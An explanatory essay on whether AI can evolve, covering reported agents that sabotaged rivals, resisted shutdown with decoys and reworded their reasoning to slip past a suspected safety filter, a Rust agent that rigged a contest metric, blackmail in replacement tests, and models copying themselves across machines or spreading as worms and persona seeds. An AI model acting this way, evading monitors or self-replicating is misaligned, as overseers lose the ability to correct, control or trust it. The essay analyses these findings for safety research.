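If a model fails dangerously in one session in a million, testers who run 10,000 sessions have about a 1% chance of seeing it happen, but a service that runs 100 million sessions a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

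Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but repeats his earlier point that breeders long succeeded without knowing about genes. A bad bull damages one herd, though, so the breeders' success is little guide to how much harm could come from a flawed model, which can serve millions of people at once.

A flaw that appears by chance in a single model is a problem for testing, even if nothing evolves. Selection occurs if testing changes which flaws survive. *African swine fever control in the context of endemic persistence* describes how this could happen on farms. Farmers in Vietnam have removed visibly sick pigs, often without laboratory tests, and this may favour strains that cause mild symptoms and keep spreading unnoticed. Tests of AI could likewise eliminate only the models that misbehave openly. Unlike a virus, which spreads by itself, a hidden flaw spreads only if the model is copied.

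Müller and colleagues add that deception gives AI leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or emerged from training. Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive. He writes that a moth's deceptive wing pattern exists because it helped earlier moths to reproduce, but that fooling people has no effect on a chatbot's future copies. This goes too far, because users' votes helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and users could vote for pleasant falsehoods in the same way. But he is right that anyone forecasting more deception needs evidence that deceptive models get copied more, and developers who catch a model deceiving people usually retrain it.

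### The "Wuhan moment"

In their original article, the three authors asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had long evolved in wild animals, whereas people have always controlled the reproduction of AI.

Müller and colleagues replied that Boudry had misunderstood them. They agree with him about the origin of the virus and accept that AI may have taken only the first steps. They meant that experts had known every conceivable route by which new animal diseases reach people, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew every route. He thinks a ban on markets selling exotic animals would have been sensible but would only have reduced the risk.

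The reply turns the comparison into an argument for acting early, and a reduction in risk is enough to support that argument. But the comparison no longer supports the suggestion that AI is close to a catastrophe. For that suggestion, the reply relies on experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other machines. It acknowledges that evolution did not produce this ability, and argues that the ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

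If feral AIs appeared, Boudry would expect a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AIs helping the defence. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, but this is less reassuring if the AIs do not depend on people as parasites depend on their hosts. Müller and colleagues cite cyanobacteria, which released so much oxygen that they made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life. The cyanobacteria did not need those organisms as hosts, so losing them did the cyanobacteria no harm.

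The 2026 warning also invokes the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious harm. Boudry distrusts the principle because excessive caution can also cause harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the burning of coal. But both sides support the most important rule, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

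### What researchers could test now

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking AI systems for five properties:

- the ability to create new instances of themselves
- instructions, memories or code that persist from one version to the next
- a way of producing variants
- some pressure that favours certain variants
- access to outside resources, such as a browser or rented computers

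The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has the middle three items on the list. It also creates new agents, but in a loop that people designed and inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agents can reach. An inspector using the list would therefore flag it as a system to watch, even though people control its selection completely. To tell domesticated systems from feral ones, the inspector would also have to ask who decides which variants reproduce and whether that person can stop the process.

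Several claims in the dispute do not have to wait for feral AI.

| Claim | A possible test | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and users undo selection for docility | Follow modified versions of a public model and compare their safety with how often people copy them | Safer versions spread at least as fast |
| Selection for intelligence weakens control | Give models of different ability the same safety training, then order them to shut down | More capable models obey at least as reliably |
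| Outward tests miss dangerous flaws | Have one team plant rare flaws in models and another search for them | The second team finds nearly all of them |
| Imperfect control breeds resistance | Let self-modifying programs multiply in a sealed network and delete some in every round | Survivors do not become harder to delete |

The claim that feral AIs would dominate people applies only to a future in which people no longer select which AIs reproduce. Sealed experiments can show whether AI programs exploit one another, as the programs in Tierra did, but not whether a society could contain them.

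It is also unclear how long dangerous traits would take to evolve. Boudry mentions thousands of generations in one essay and millions in another, while Müller and colleagues expect AI to need far fewer because it can design its own variants. The number of generations depends on how many changes separate the starting program from the dangerous one. In Tierra, a single changed instruction was enough to produce a parasite, because the copying code the parasite lacked was already in its neighbours' memory.

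## Agents that fought over shared computers

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described agents that sabotaged one another much as rival organisms might, although they had not evolved to do so. The case tests a common assumption in the debate over selection, that such tendencies must be programmed in or evolve over many generations. Boudry stated this assumption most plainly.

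### Three agents and one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. In each run, three copies of one Claude model worked for four hours, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). All three had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine. Each had instructions to use a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. At first, none knew about the others.

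With every model tested, the agents soon interpreted the interference as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another. They cut off rivals' access, repeatedly shut down rivals' programs and planted harmful code that appeared to belong to another agent. Some of this code could copy itself, which is different from an AI model copying itself.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and sorted them by outcome. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all the agents agreed to a resolution. Some episodes never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

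These figures describe only how the runs ended, so the 98% for Mythos 5 may include runs with earlier conflict. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access. Anthropic says it saw sabotage "consistently" but doesn't say how many runs contained it.

Only the model changed between conditions. Newer models reached more truces, but they are both more capable and trained differently, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of capability and training. Anthropic doubts that capability alone explains the truces, because the Mythos models were also good at locking rivals out. It suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they did not consider what the other agents were trying to do.

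Agents that made peace usually worked out that the others had been given instructions that conflicted with their own. Many then apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Rust won, and the losing agents gave up their assignments. No user had agreed to the contest, so even a peaceful ending could leave the agents deciding whose instructions would be carried out.

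### Agents that tried to stay running

On the fourth machine, the agents mostly attacked one another's work. Anthropic reported a clearer case of self-preservation with Mythos 5. Agents were working on mathematics problems, and a faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on the number of requests they could make. Many of the agents shut down the others and used disguises and decoys to try to avoid being shut down themselves.

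Some of the agents wrongly concluded that a safety filter was stopping them because of words in their reasoning, and decided to change their wording to get past it. This is the most worrying detail because it means they were willing to evade what they believed was a safeguard. Anthropic had observed only one incident of this kind, though it involved many agents, so nobody can say how often it would happen elsewhere.

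Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers pre-release tests of Mythos 5, states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. Analyses of its internal activity indicate that it recognises these actions as transgressive while carrying them out, so ignorance does not seem to explain such behaviour.

The setting is not unusual either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), which covers the company's Risk Report of 14 August, notes that Anthropic uses Mythos 5 heavily for its own coding and agentic work. In the Risk Report, Anthropic judged the expected harm from known misbehaviour to be low, partly because the models were pursuing the tasks they had been given. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the company finds this more reassuring than it should. The worry is justified,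 because other agents are still locked out even if the agent responsible was pursuing its assigned task.

### Why selection is a poor explanation

The agents did not meet Lewontin's conditions within the experiment, though a biologist who saw only the sabotage might suspect a long arms race. They defended territory, used camouflage and answered each attack with a stronger one. But each run began with three copies of the same model, so there was no heritable variation between them. No agent passed on what it had learned to the agents in the next run, and the winner of a fight left no more descendants than the losers.

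The agents behaved alike because they had the same model and similar tasks. Anthropic also found this uniformity among agents that weren't fighting. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch of their code. In another, agents sharing a job queue with limited capacity all tried to get in by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Every agent had hit on the same bad idea, though to an observer this could look like selfish strains competing for a scarce resource.

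The fighting also shows that shared code alone does not guarantee that AIs will side with one another, since the agents that attacked each other were copies of one model. Hendrycks had used kin selection to warn that AIs with the same code might favour one another over people, as close relatives favour each other. The fighting doesn't refute him, because kin selection acts over generations and these agents did not know at first who their rivals were.

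Selection could still have contributed indirectly. Companies prefer agents that keep working when something goes wrong, and a model with that trait may sell better and influence its successors. Sabotage would then be a by-product of selection for persistence. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it is about past choices by developers and customers, and a fight between three agents is not evidence for it. Explaining the fight also requires a cause that can operate within a single run.

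### Staying active as a means to an end

The oldest explanation of this kind is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out a version of it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it. Money, computing power and access to machines help with almost any task, and so does staying on until the task is finished. An agent told to translate a program therefore has a reason to stay active even if it doesn't value its own existence.

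We can write the reasoning as a simple condition. Resisting a shutdown pays, from the standpoint of the task, when

V × (p − s) > C

Here V is how much the agent values finishing the task, p is the chance that the task gets done if the agent keeps running, and s is the chance if it stops. C is the downside of resisting, including whatever weight the agent gives to harming others. Suppose p is 0.9 and s is 0.1. The agent will then resist unless C is more than 80% of V. If another agent will take over the job and is just as likely to finish it, s is also 0.9 and the left side is zero, so even a small C makes resistance pointless.

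In Anthropic's experiment, s was low because the three agents were working towards different results, so an agent working in Rust could not count on a rival to finish the Rust version. The same reasoning can also give agents a reason not to fight. If fighting leaves the program broken for everyone, each agent has almost no chance of success, while a fair contest between three equal competitors gives each a one-in-three chance.

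The model does not have to do this calculation or want anything in the human sense. It may only have learned which actions tend to get tasks done. Anyone who thinks self-preservation must come from evolution or deliberate programming has to explain why it could not also arise because it helps a model complete tasks. Even Drexler allowed for this in agents designed to pursue one goal for a long time.

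### Human stories and trained habits

Another possibility, which Drexler also raised, is that the agents were imitating the people whose text they learned from. That text includes novels about computers that refuse to be switched off and many accounts of feuds between programmers. If the agents were continuing such stories, their behaviour should depend heavily on wording. It should be more common when the set-up reads like a thriller than when the same facts appear in a maintenance log.

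Training may also have directly rewarded agents for removing programs that were in their way. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a high score, and an agent that removes an obstacle can go on to finish its task, whereas giving up scores nothing. If some of those obstacles could have stopped the agent, training may have rewarded it for staying active, though nobody intended this. A habit formed this way should vary with the training method, and the agent may keep it where it no longer helps.

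There is some direct evidence that training can produce ruthless behaviour. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson discusses Vending Bench Arena, a business simulation in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared. Anderson also suggests that as reinforcement learning becomes more aggressive, agents may become so eager to complete their tasks that small mistakes lead to surprising conflicts.

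But Opus 4.8 still fought in the shared-server experiment. One of its agents gave a harmless-looking name to a script that killed rival programs, and another later admitted that it had "behaved badly". So the training that caused the trouble in the business simulation cannot fully explain the sabotage. General training to finish tasks despite obstacles is a better candidate explanation, but Anthropic has not published a version of the experiment without that training.

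### What the transcripts favour

The agents' written reasoning mostly fits the first explanation, in which sabotage was a means to finishing the task. An agent running on Mythos Preview considered removing its rivals' access, which it called "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would make the program unusable, and did not mention its own survival. Agents that reached a truce took down their defences, though an agent that mainly wanted to stay running would have had reason to leave them up.

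This explanation fits the agents that lost the contest less well. They could have gone back to fighting, and an agent that cared only about its assignment might have done so. They accepted the loss instead, which suggests that training had also given them some tendency to keep agreements or defer to a fair result. In terms of the condition above, C was high enough to outweigh the task.

Imitation has less support here than it might elsewhere. The agents' writing about war and camouflage is weak evidence for it, because models describe nearly everything in words borrowed from people. The task itself was routine software maintenance. Imitation is more plausible in tests that Anthropic ran in 2025 on 16 models from several companies, because the scenarios were much closer to the plot of a film. Models in fictional firms could read sensitive emails, and some turned to blackmail when that was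 the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

Transcripts can also mislead, because the reasoning a model writes down may not include everything that affects its behaviour. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5 often recognises when it is being tested but doesn't always say so, so it may have agreed to some of its truces because it recognised a test. Most likely, training produced a strong tendency to finish tasks, the conflicting instructions turned other agents into obstacles, and further training determined how far each model would go.

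Behaviour that looks evolved is not evidence of natural selection, since agents with no history of competing for survival can produce it in an afternoon. Agents can also be unsafe without natural selection, because a domesticated agent can still lock an administrator out of a server.

### A drive or the appearance of one

Boudry would probably answer that the agents only appeared to have a drive, as he has said something similar about deception by chatbots. The evidence here partly supports him, because the agents protected themselves or their work for the sake of tasks people had given them, and many stopped when they understood the situation.

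However, this answer limits the claim that self-preservation drives need evolution or programming. If resisting shutdown counts as self-preservation only when a drive lies behind it, the claim is about what goes on inside AI agents and can't be used to predict whether they will resist shutdown. What goes on inside them still matters, because a drive would appear in many more situations than a strategy tied to one task, and would be harder to remove.

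Experiments could distinguish the possibilities by changing the circumstances in which an agent faces shutdown.

| Change | A means to the task | Imitation of stories | A trained habit | A drive to keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent will finish the task | Resistance falls | Depends on the wording | Little change | Little change |
| The threat appears in dull technical language | Little change | Resistance falls | Little change | Little change |
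| The threat is unlike anything in training | Little change | Depends on the wording | Resistance falls | Little change |
| Staying active would ruin the task | The agent stops | Depends on the wording | Little change | The agent stays active |

The last row is the most direct test of Boudry's answer. An agent that gives up its own task to stay active is doing more than using survival as a means to an end, especially if it does this in many unrelated settings and loses something by doing so.

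Anthropic's 2025 tests only partly addressed this question, by using the threat of replacement and a conflict over goals as separate triggers. A model that misbehaves when threatened only with replacement may have a drive to survive, but it may also be trying to finish its work, which it cannot do once replaced. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to test a model that believes its successor will do the job equally well.

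## AI models that copy themselves between machines

AI could become feral only if models could set up working copies of themselves without a person arranging it. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of that ability. Zhou and Freeman think small models may be months away from spreading across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. Switching off one machine would not stop such a population, but the population might take days to double.

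### What the tests measured

A copied model does nothing until it runs on the new machine. In Anthropic's tests, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. If setting up another copy took 100,000 tokens of output, the boxes would need about three days to produce them, and the copy would need 15 more boxes.

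To test the whole process, Anthropic built a network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model that anyone can download, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. With only five trials, GLM-5.2's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists other limits that the researchers acknowledged. The devices required no login, so the result is an upper bound on real-world success. The model directing the process ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. The forecast that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 is a rough estimate.

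Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' software had launched the programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines had no passwords. The instructions matter less than he suggests, since a person could give a model the same instructions and release it. Other critics pointed out that the programs relied on a separate server. This is a bigger problem, because if one server does all the reasoning, switching it off stops the spread.

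Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had already shown copying without such a server. They gave one set of instructions to Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on a machine in Canada. It copied its weights, its software and the instructions to a machine in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made one in India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. So a model has copied itself in the full sense, but only between powerful data-centre machines that the researchers had made easy to enter and left undefended. Nobody has yet shown this on television boxes.

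In most of their experiments, Air and colleagues measured how often a model could produce a single working copy.

| Model | Release | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The improvement is large, but the Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5-122B rather than themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in only 19% of its own runs. An outbreak started by Opus 4.6 would therefore slow down after one generation, because the copies would be worse at copying than Opus 4.6.

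All these percentages leave out runs where the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and its success rate falls from 19% to 7% if refusals count as failures. Any forecast of spread should include refusals, because a copy that refuses makes no further copies. Copies of this model succeeded in 9% of runs against a second machine and 6% against a third, again leaving out refusals. Those machines had different weaknesses from the first, so the decline does not show that the copies were getting worse.

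An earlier baseline is *RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which breaks self-copying into parts such as renting a computer, obtaining weights and staying in operation. The best model, given ten tries at each task, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of 20 on the hardest versions. Allowing ten tries makes a big difference, because a model that succeeds on 7% of single tries will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. The models were good at renting computers but failed identity checks and struggled to set up agents that would last. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the benchmark, concluded that current models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

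The later experiments do not show that models have overcome all those difficulties. An agent that takes over a machine avoids the identity check needed to rent one. Success rates also depend heavily on what counts as copying. In *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), models succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts (65%), but the easiest task was to duplicate some code within one folder, and no task went beyond one generation of copies.

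The closest thing to an outbreak so far is an experiment described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and this one used a language model to plan each step. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chain of copies had seven generations. The worm grew from one copy to about 20 in seven days, an average doubling time of 1.6 days. Early growth was probably faster, because there were more machines left to reach. It helped the worm that nobody was removing copies, but Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding.

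### How fast defenders would have to remove copies

Exact copies of an AI model can fill a network without natural selection, since there are no variants to select between. An epidemic model can treat each machine as an individual and count it as infected if it runs a copy. The epidemic model then requires only that an infected machine can infect another, which these experiments show.

Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many machines each copy tries to reach before someone removes it. A copy that succeeds 33% of the time has to try more than three machines to leave more than one new copy on average (an R0 above 1). At a success rate of 6%, it has to try at least 17. Air and colleagues gave each copy one target, so their experiments couldn't measure how many machines a copy would reach in practice.

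The doubling time allows a more direct calculation. Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days when nobody removes any. It then grows by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, each day. To hold the number steady, defenders must leave 1/1.26 of the copies in place each day, which is about 79%. They therefore have to remove about 21% a day. For any doubling time of T days, the daily share to remove is

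1 − 2^(−1/T)

This gives 50% for a doubling time of one day and 9% for a week, so "a doubling time of days" covers situations that require very different amounts of effort.

The number of vulnerable devices also limits growth. Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days at the start, copies look for devices at random, and each device becomes vulnerable again as soon as someone removes the copy. As copies occupy more of the vulnerable devices, each copy finds free ones less often, so growth slows.

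| Copies removed per day | Growth at the start | Vulnerable devices occupied in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 3 days | 100% |
| 10% | Doubles every 5.5 days | 54% |
| 20% | Doubles every 88 days | 3% |
| 21% | Roughly steady | 0% |
| 30% | Halves every 5.5 days | 0% |

A defence that falls just short of the threshold can still keep the outbreak small. Fixing the weakness when removing the copy would work even better, because the model could not then copy itself back onto the device.

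Researchers have not measured the most important inputs to this calculation. They don't know how many real devices a small model could enter and run on. The doubling time is an estimate, and a test on devices without logins is weak evidence of how long a copy would spend looking for a suitable device. The removal rate may be the hardest input to guess. At the 21% threshold, a copy lasts between four and five days on average. Few people inspect their television box that often, but many unplug it or switch it off.

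That matters most for a model spread across many devices. If each of the 15 boxes in Anthropic's experiment had a 2% chance of going offline on a given day, the chance of losing at least one would be about 26%. Unless the model could replace a missing box, copies would disappear faster than the 21% threshold even if nobody looked for them. Copies of Guan and colleagues' worm on weak machines similarly relied on captured machines with powerful processors to answer their questions, so removing enough of the powerful machines would leave the other copies unable to plan.

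### The record of computer worms

Ordinary worms have spread much faster than this. In January 2003 the Slammer worm doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, according to measurements by David Moore and colleagues, and it reached most of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Growing from one copy to a million takes about 20 doublings, which would take less than three minutes at Slammer's initial speed and 60 days at one doubling every three days.

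Size explains part of the difference. Slammer was 376 bytes long. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) installed a compressed model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap home computer. The model's file was 768 megabytes, about two million times as large as Slammer. The model was also not very capable. Saxton gave it a list of three devices it could control, and it reported switching on a garage light that was not on the list and didn't exist.

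Older worms could enter only machines with the weaknesses their creators had chosen. WannaCry, which hit hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, used a weakness that Microsoft had patched months earlier. Guan and colleagues argue that patching such a fixed set of flaws has been enough to interrupt worms, but won't be enough against a worm that works out a new approach for each machine. In epidemic terms, a patch may no longer make a machine immune, because the worm can look for another way in. The number of vulnerable machines then depends partly on how capable the model is.

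Some older programs did alter their own code. Since about 1990, virus writers have made polymorphic viruses, which encrypt each copy differently so that antivirus software can't recognise them by a fixed pattern. These changes resemble mutations because they vary between copies and affect survival, but they usually aren't inherited, since the virus encrypts every new copy in a new way. The part of the virus that does the copying stays the same.

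The important changes to computer worms came from people. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, fetched updates from web addresses that it calculated each day. When defenders began to block those addresses, its programmers read about the defence and released a version that could choose from 50,000 a day. Although they designed this change, from the outside it looked like a parasite evolving resistance. No well-documented worm has become more dangerous by accumulating random changes, perhaps because a random change to ordinary software usually breaks it. Tierra and Avida use programming languages in which a random change is much more likely to leave a working program.

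The newsletter Import AI (2026) predicts that the internet will become a complex ecology in which self-copying agents find their own niches, and suggests that people may need to release defensive agents as "white blood cells". Someone tried a version of this in 2003 with the Welchia worm, which spread between computers, removed another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Its traffic disrupted the networks it was supposed to protect. A defensive agent that copies itself raises the removal rate, but it also starts a second outbreak that someone has to control.

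### What evolution would need in addition

For evolution to begin, copies would have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit. Such differences are unlikely to start in the weights, because computers copy files exactly and training a model takes much more computing power than running it. Some of the agents that Air and colleagues tested also downloaded fresh weights from a public website instead of sending their own, so any change in the parent's weights would not be passed on.

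Compression is a more plausible source of variation in the weights. An agent can round the weights to fit a model onto a smaller device, and later copies will inherit the rounding. A smaller file takes less time to send, so compressed variants might spread faster for the same reason that Tierra's short parasites did. This advantage would end once the model became too unreliable to copy itself.

Instructions and notes can change much more easily than weights. Nolan reports that small models in the first generation succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time. After models began leaving notes for later copies, the success rate peaked at 84%, though the typical improvement may be smaller. Later copies still inherited something useful without any change to the weights.

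Performance can also rise without selection. If every copy leaves one successor and adds a helpful line to the notes, no variant leaves more copies than another, so the covariance term in the Price equation is zero and the whole improvement falls under transmission. For selection to occur, copies with better notes would have to leave more descendants, and those descendants would have to keep the notes. Air and colleagues' experiments suggest how this might work with instructions. They tried 22 versions of the prompt and saw many refusals. If copies passed on different versions, and some led to fewer refusals, those versions would spread. But in the chain across three continents, every copy received the same prompt.

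Selection also takes many generations, so an outbreak that lasts only a few weeks gives a rare variant very little time to spread. Suppose one copy in a million has a change that lets it leave 50% more copies than the others in each generation. The ratio of changed copies to the others grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation, so the variant takes about 34 generations to reach half the population, or about 100 days at three days per generation. In seven generations, the most that Guan and colleagues observed, its share would have risen from 1 in a million to about 17 in a million.

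### Adaptation without selection

An intelligent copier may not need those 34 generations. The worm that Guan and colleagues built adapted without earlier copies having to fail and die out first. It changed its approach when an attempt failed, and it read published security notices to exploit three weaknesses that had become public only after the model's training ended.

Mutation rate and population size matter a great deal for resistance in bacteria, but they are a poor guide to whether a self-copying AI model will get around a countermeasure. That depends mainly on whether the model can solve the problem at all. If it can, resistance may appear on the first day, which undermines forecasts that assume resistance can develop only over generations. If it can't, a million copies may be little better than one, because they share the same weights and will probably try similar things. Bacteria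 vary more, so a few may survive a treatment that kills the rest.

Natural selection favours whatever increases the number of copies, whether or not anything aims at that, while a self-copying model that reasons adapts to its task. Both favour spreading if the model's instructions are to spread as widely as possible. But a capable model instructed to find one document and stop may become better at finding documents and then make no more copies. Knowing what a reasoning model is trying to do may therefore be more useful for a forecast than knowing which biological conditions it meets.

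But selection could still act on changes that a self-copying model designs. Some changes will work better than others, and if copies pass them on, the better ones can become more common. Hendrycks and the 2026 warning about evolvable AI both allow for variants that are designed instead of random. An evolutionary framing therefore doesn't have to assume that change is slow and undirected.

Experiments on a sealed network could show how much selection adds. In one version, each copy would make exactly one successor and pass on its notes, so learning could accumulate but selection could not act. In another, copies could make as many successors as they were able to. A third would erase the notes to show how much each copy could work out by itself. If performance improved as fast with one successor each as with unlimited copying, selection would have contributed nothing, even if the outcome looked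 like evolution.

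## Chatbot personas described as parasites

A persona can spread between AI systems without any model copying itself, because users can paste a short text from one chatbot into another. In September 2025 the researcher Adele Lopez described an apparent example in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Chatbots were taking on a mystical character and encouraging their users to evoke it elsewhere. Lopez called these characters Spiral Personas, after a symbol that recurred in their writing, and compared the ones that harmed their users to parasites.

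The parasite comparison explains the cases only if something passes from one chat to the next and affects how often people pass it on. The cases could instead have a common cause if GPT-4o, a very popular model, tended to produce the same character for many users separately.

### What Lopez found

Lopez wanted to know what chatbots were doing with users who had reportedly become psychotic. She went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and later said she had recorded 115 cases on Reddit. She found almost no such cases from before January 2025. A few appeared over the next three months, and the number jumped at the start of April.

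Nearly all of the cases involved ChatGPT, probably running GPT-4o. GPT-4o was already almost a year old, so its launch does not explain the timing of the jump. The update that made it flatter users came too late, near the end of April. Lopez suspects an earlier update, released on 27 March. Users often credited a third update, which let ChatGPT refer to past chats, but OpenAI released it on 10 April, after the jump.

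Typically, a user announced on Reddit that their chatbot had "awakened". The two then posted as a "dyad", with the chatbot writing most of the text. The posts focused on spirals, recursion and consciousness, used alchemical symbols, and described the lack of memory between chats as an "ache". Posts about the user's earlier interests dwindled. People seemed especially prone to this if they used cannabis or psychedelics heavily, had a mental illness or brain injury, or were interested in mysticism. To Lopez's surprise, sexual or romantic role play did not seem to matter.

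According to *Parasitic AI*, Lopez's March 2026 article for CivAI, about 30% of dyads went on to start a project, such as a manifesto, a forum or a campaign for AI rights. Many projects also produced texts for evoking personas, which were of two kinds.

- **Seeds** are short prompts that elicit a persona of this general type in a new chat.
- **Spores** are collections of information about one particular persona. They let a user restore it in a new chat or move it to another company's model.

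Users mostly kept spores for themselves but posted seeds for others to try. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half produced the expected kind of persona. Most seeds looked fairly innocent, though one dyad was spreading seeds with explicit instructions to change how the user understood reality.

Lopez stressed that psychosis was the exception and that many cases looked benign. The effects ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. She still judged that most of the personas were parasitic, mainly because they reinforced their users' false beliefs. She based that judgement largely on public posts, from which it is hard to tell how the users were doing otherwise.

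### What the sample can show

The posts show that the pattern existed and roughly when it became visible on Reddit. They don't show how common it was among chatbot users, because Lopez had no denominator. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports her estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, and she put ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million. That is about one case for every 19,000 users. With so many users, even a very rare reaction to a chatbot would produce thousands of cases without any transmission.

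The users also selected themselves by posting. A persona that asked its user to keep quiet would never have entered the sample, so the personas Lopez found were bound to look as if they promoted their own spread. Their resemblance to one another has a similar problem, because Lopez recognised cases partly by their spirals and symbols and might have missed personas that wrote about other subjects.

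### From parasites to predictions

*Persona Parasitology* (2026), also on LessWrong, asks what the comparison with parasites predicts. Three parasitologists read *Persona Parasitology* and found its biology broadly sensible.

The post argues that the replicator, the thing that gets copied, is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people. The persona is more like a symptom of that pattern, as a cough is a symptom of a virus.

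The parasite framing separates what a persona says it wants from what makes the pattern spread. CivAI gives an example in which two chatbots exchanged messages through their users in base64, a simple code. They agreed on nonviolence and the protection of children. A later message set out a schedule for spreading the personas, with three short posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two Medium articles a week. The personas' stated aims may have been kind, but readers can't use them to judge how aggressively the pattern will spread. The distinction is useful even if personas don't evolve, because it directs attention to what a persona gets its users to do. It also applies when a persona expresses suffering, since sympathy may lead users to pass the pattern on.

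Most of the predictions come from the theory of virulence, the harm a parasite does to its host. A parasite can often spread faster by taking more from its host, but it infects fewer hosts overall if its host dies too soon. Suppose a mild strain infects one new host a day for 20 days, while a harsh strain infects three a day but kills its host after four days. The mild strain causes 20 new infections and the harsh one 12. If the harsh strain also leaves eggs in the soil that later infect another 15 hosts, its total rises to 27, and selection favors it instead. The way a parasite spreads therefore affects how harmful it evolves to be.

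| Route | What happens in biology | Chatbot counterpart | Expected harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | The host must stay active long enough to pass the parasite on | A user keeps up a private relationship with a persona for months | Low |
| A carrier | Another animal takes the parasite to new hosts | A user posts seeds on forums | Higher, though the user must stay well enough to post |
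| The environment | The parasite survives outside its host | Posts enter the training data of later models | Potentially the highest |
| Between AIs | Some of the worst human pandemics came from animals | Chatbots exchange messages | Uncertain, since spreading does not depend on the user's health |

The post makes four main predictions.

1. **Strains will specialise.** Parasites that compete tend to become good at one route because they can't be good at all of them. Some personas should therefore become suited to long relationships and others to rapid posting, and some should attract people with no interest in mysticism. If the phenomenon still looks uniform in late 2026, or if individual personas use several routes, the post counts that against the framing.
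2. **Useful features will persist and decorative ones will drift.** Personas should converge on behaviour that helps them survive a move between models, such as seeking continuity, spreading seeds and arguing for AI rights. Spirals and alchemical symbols should be less stable, as the surfaces of pathogens are. The post concedes that religions have kept decorative features for thousands of years.
3. **Countermeasures will lead to evasion.** Immune defences favour parasites that escape them. If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months.
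4. **Harm will split.** Strains that need a functioning user should become milder, while others can stay harsh or become harsher. Very mild and very harmful cases should therefore persist while the middle thins out. The post is particularly unsure about this one.

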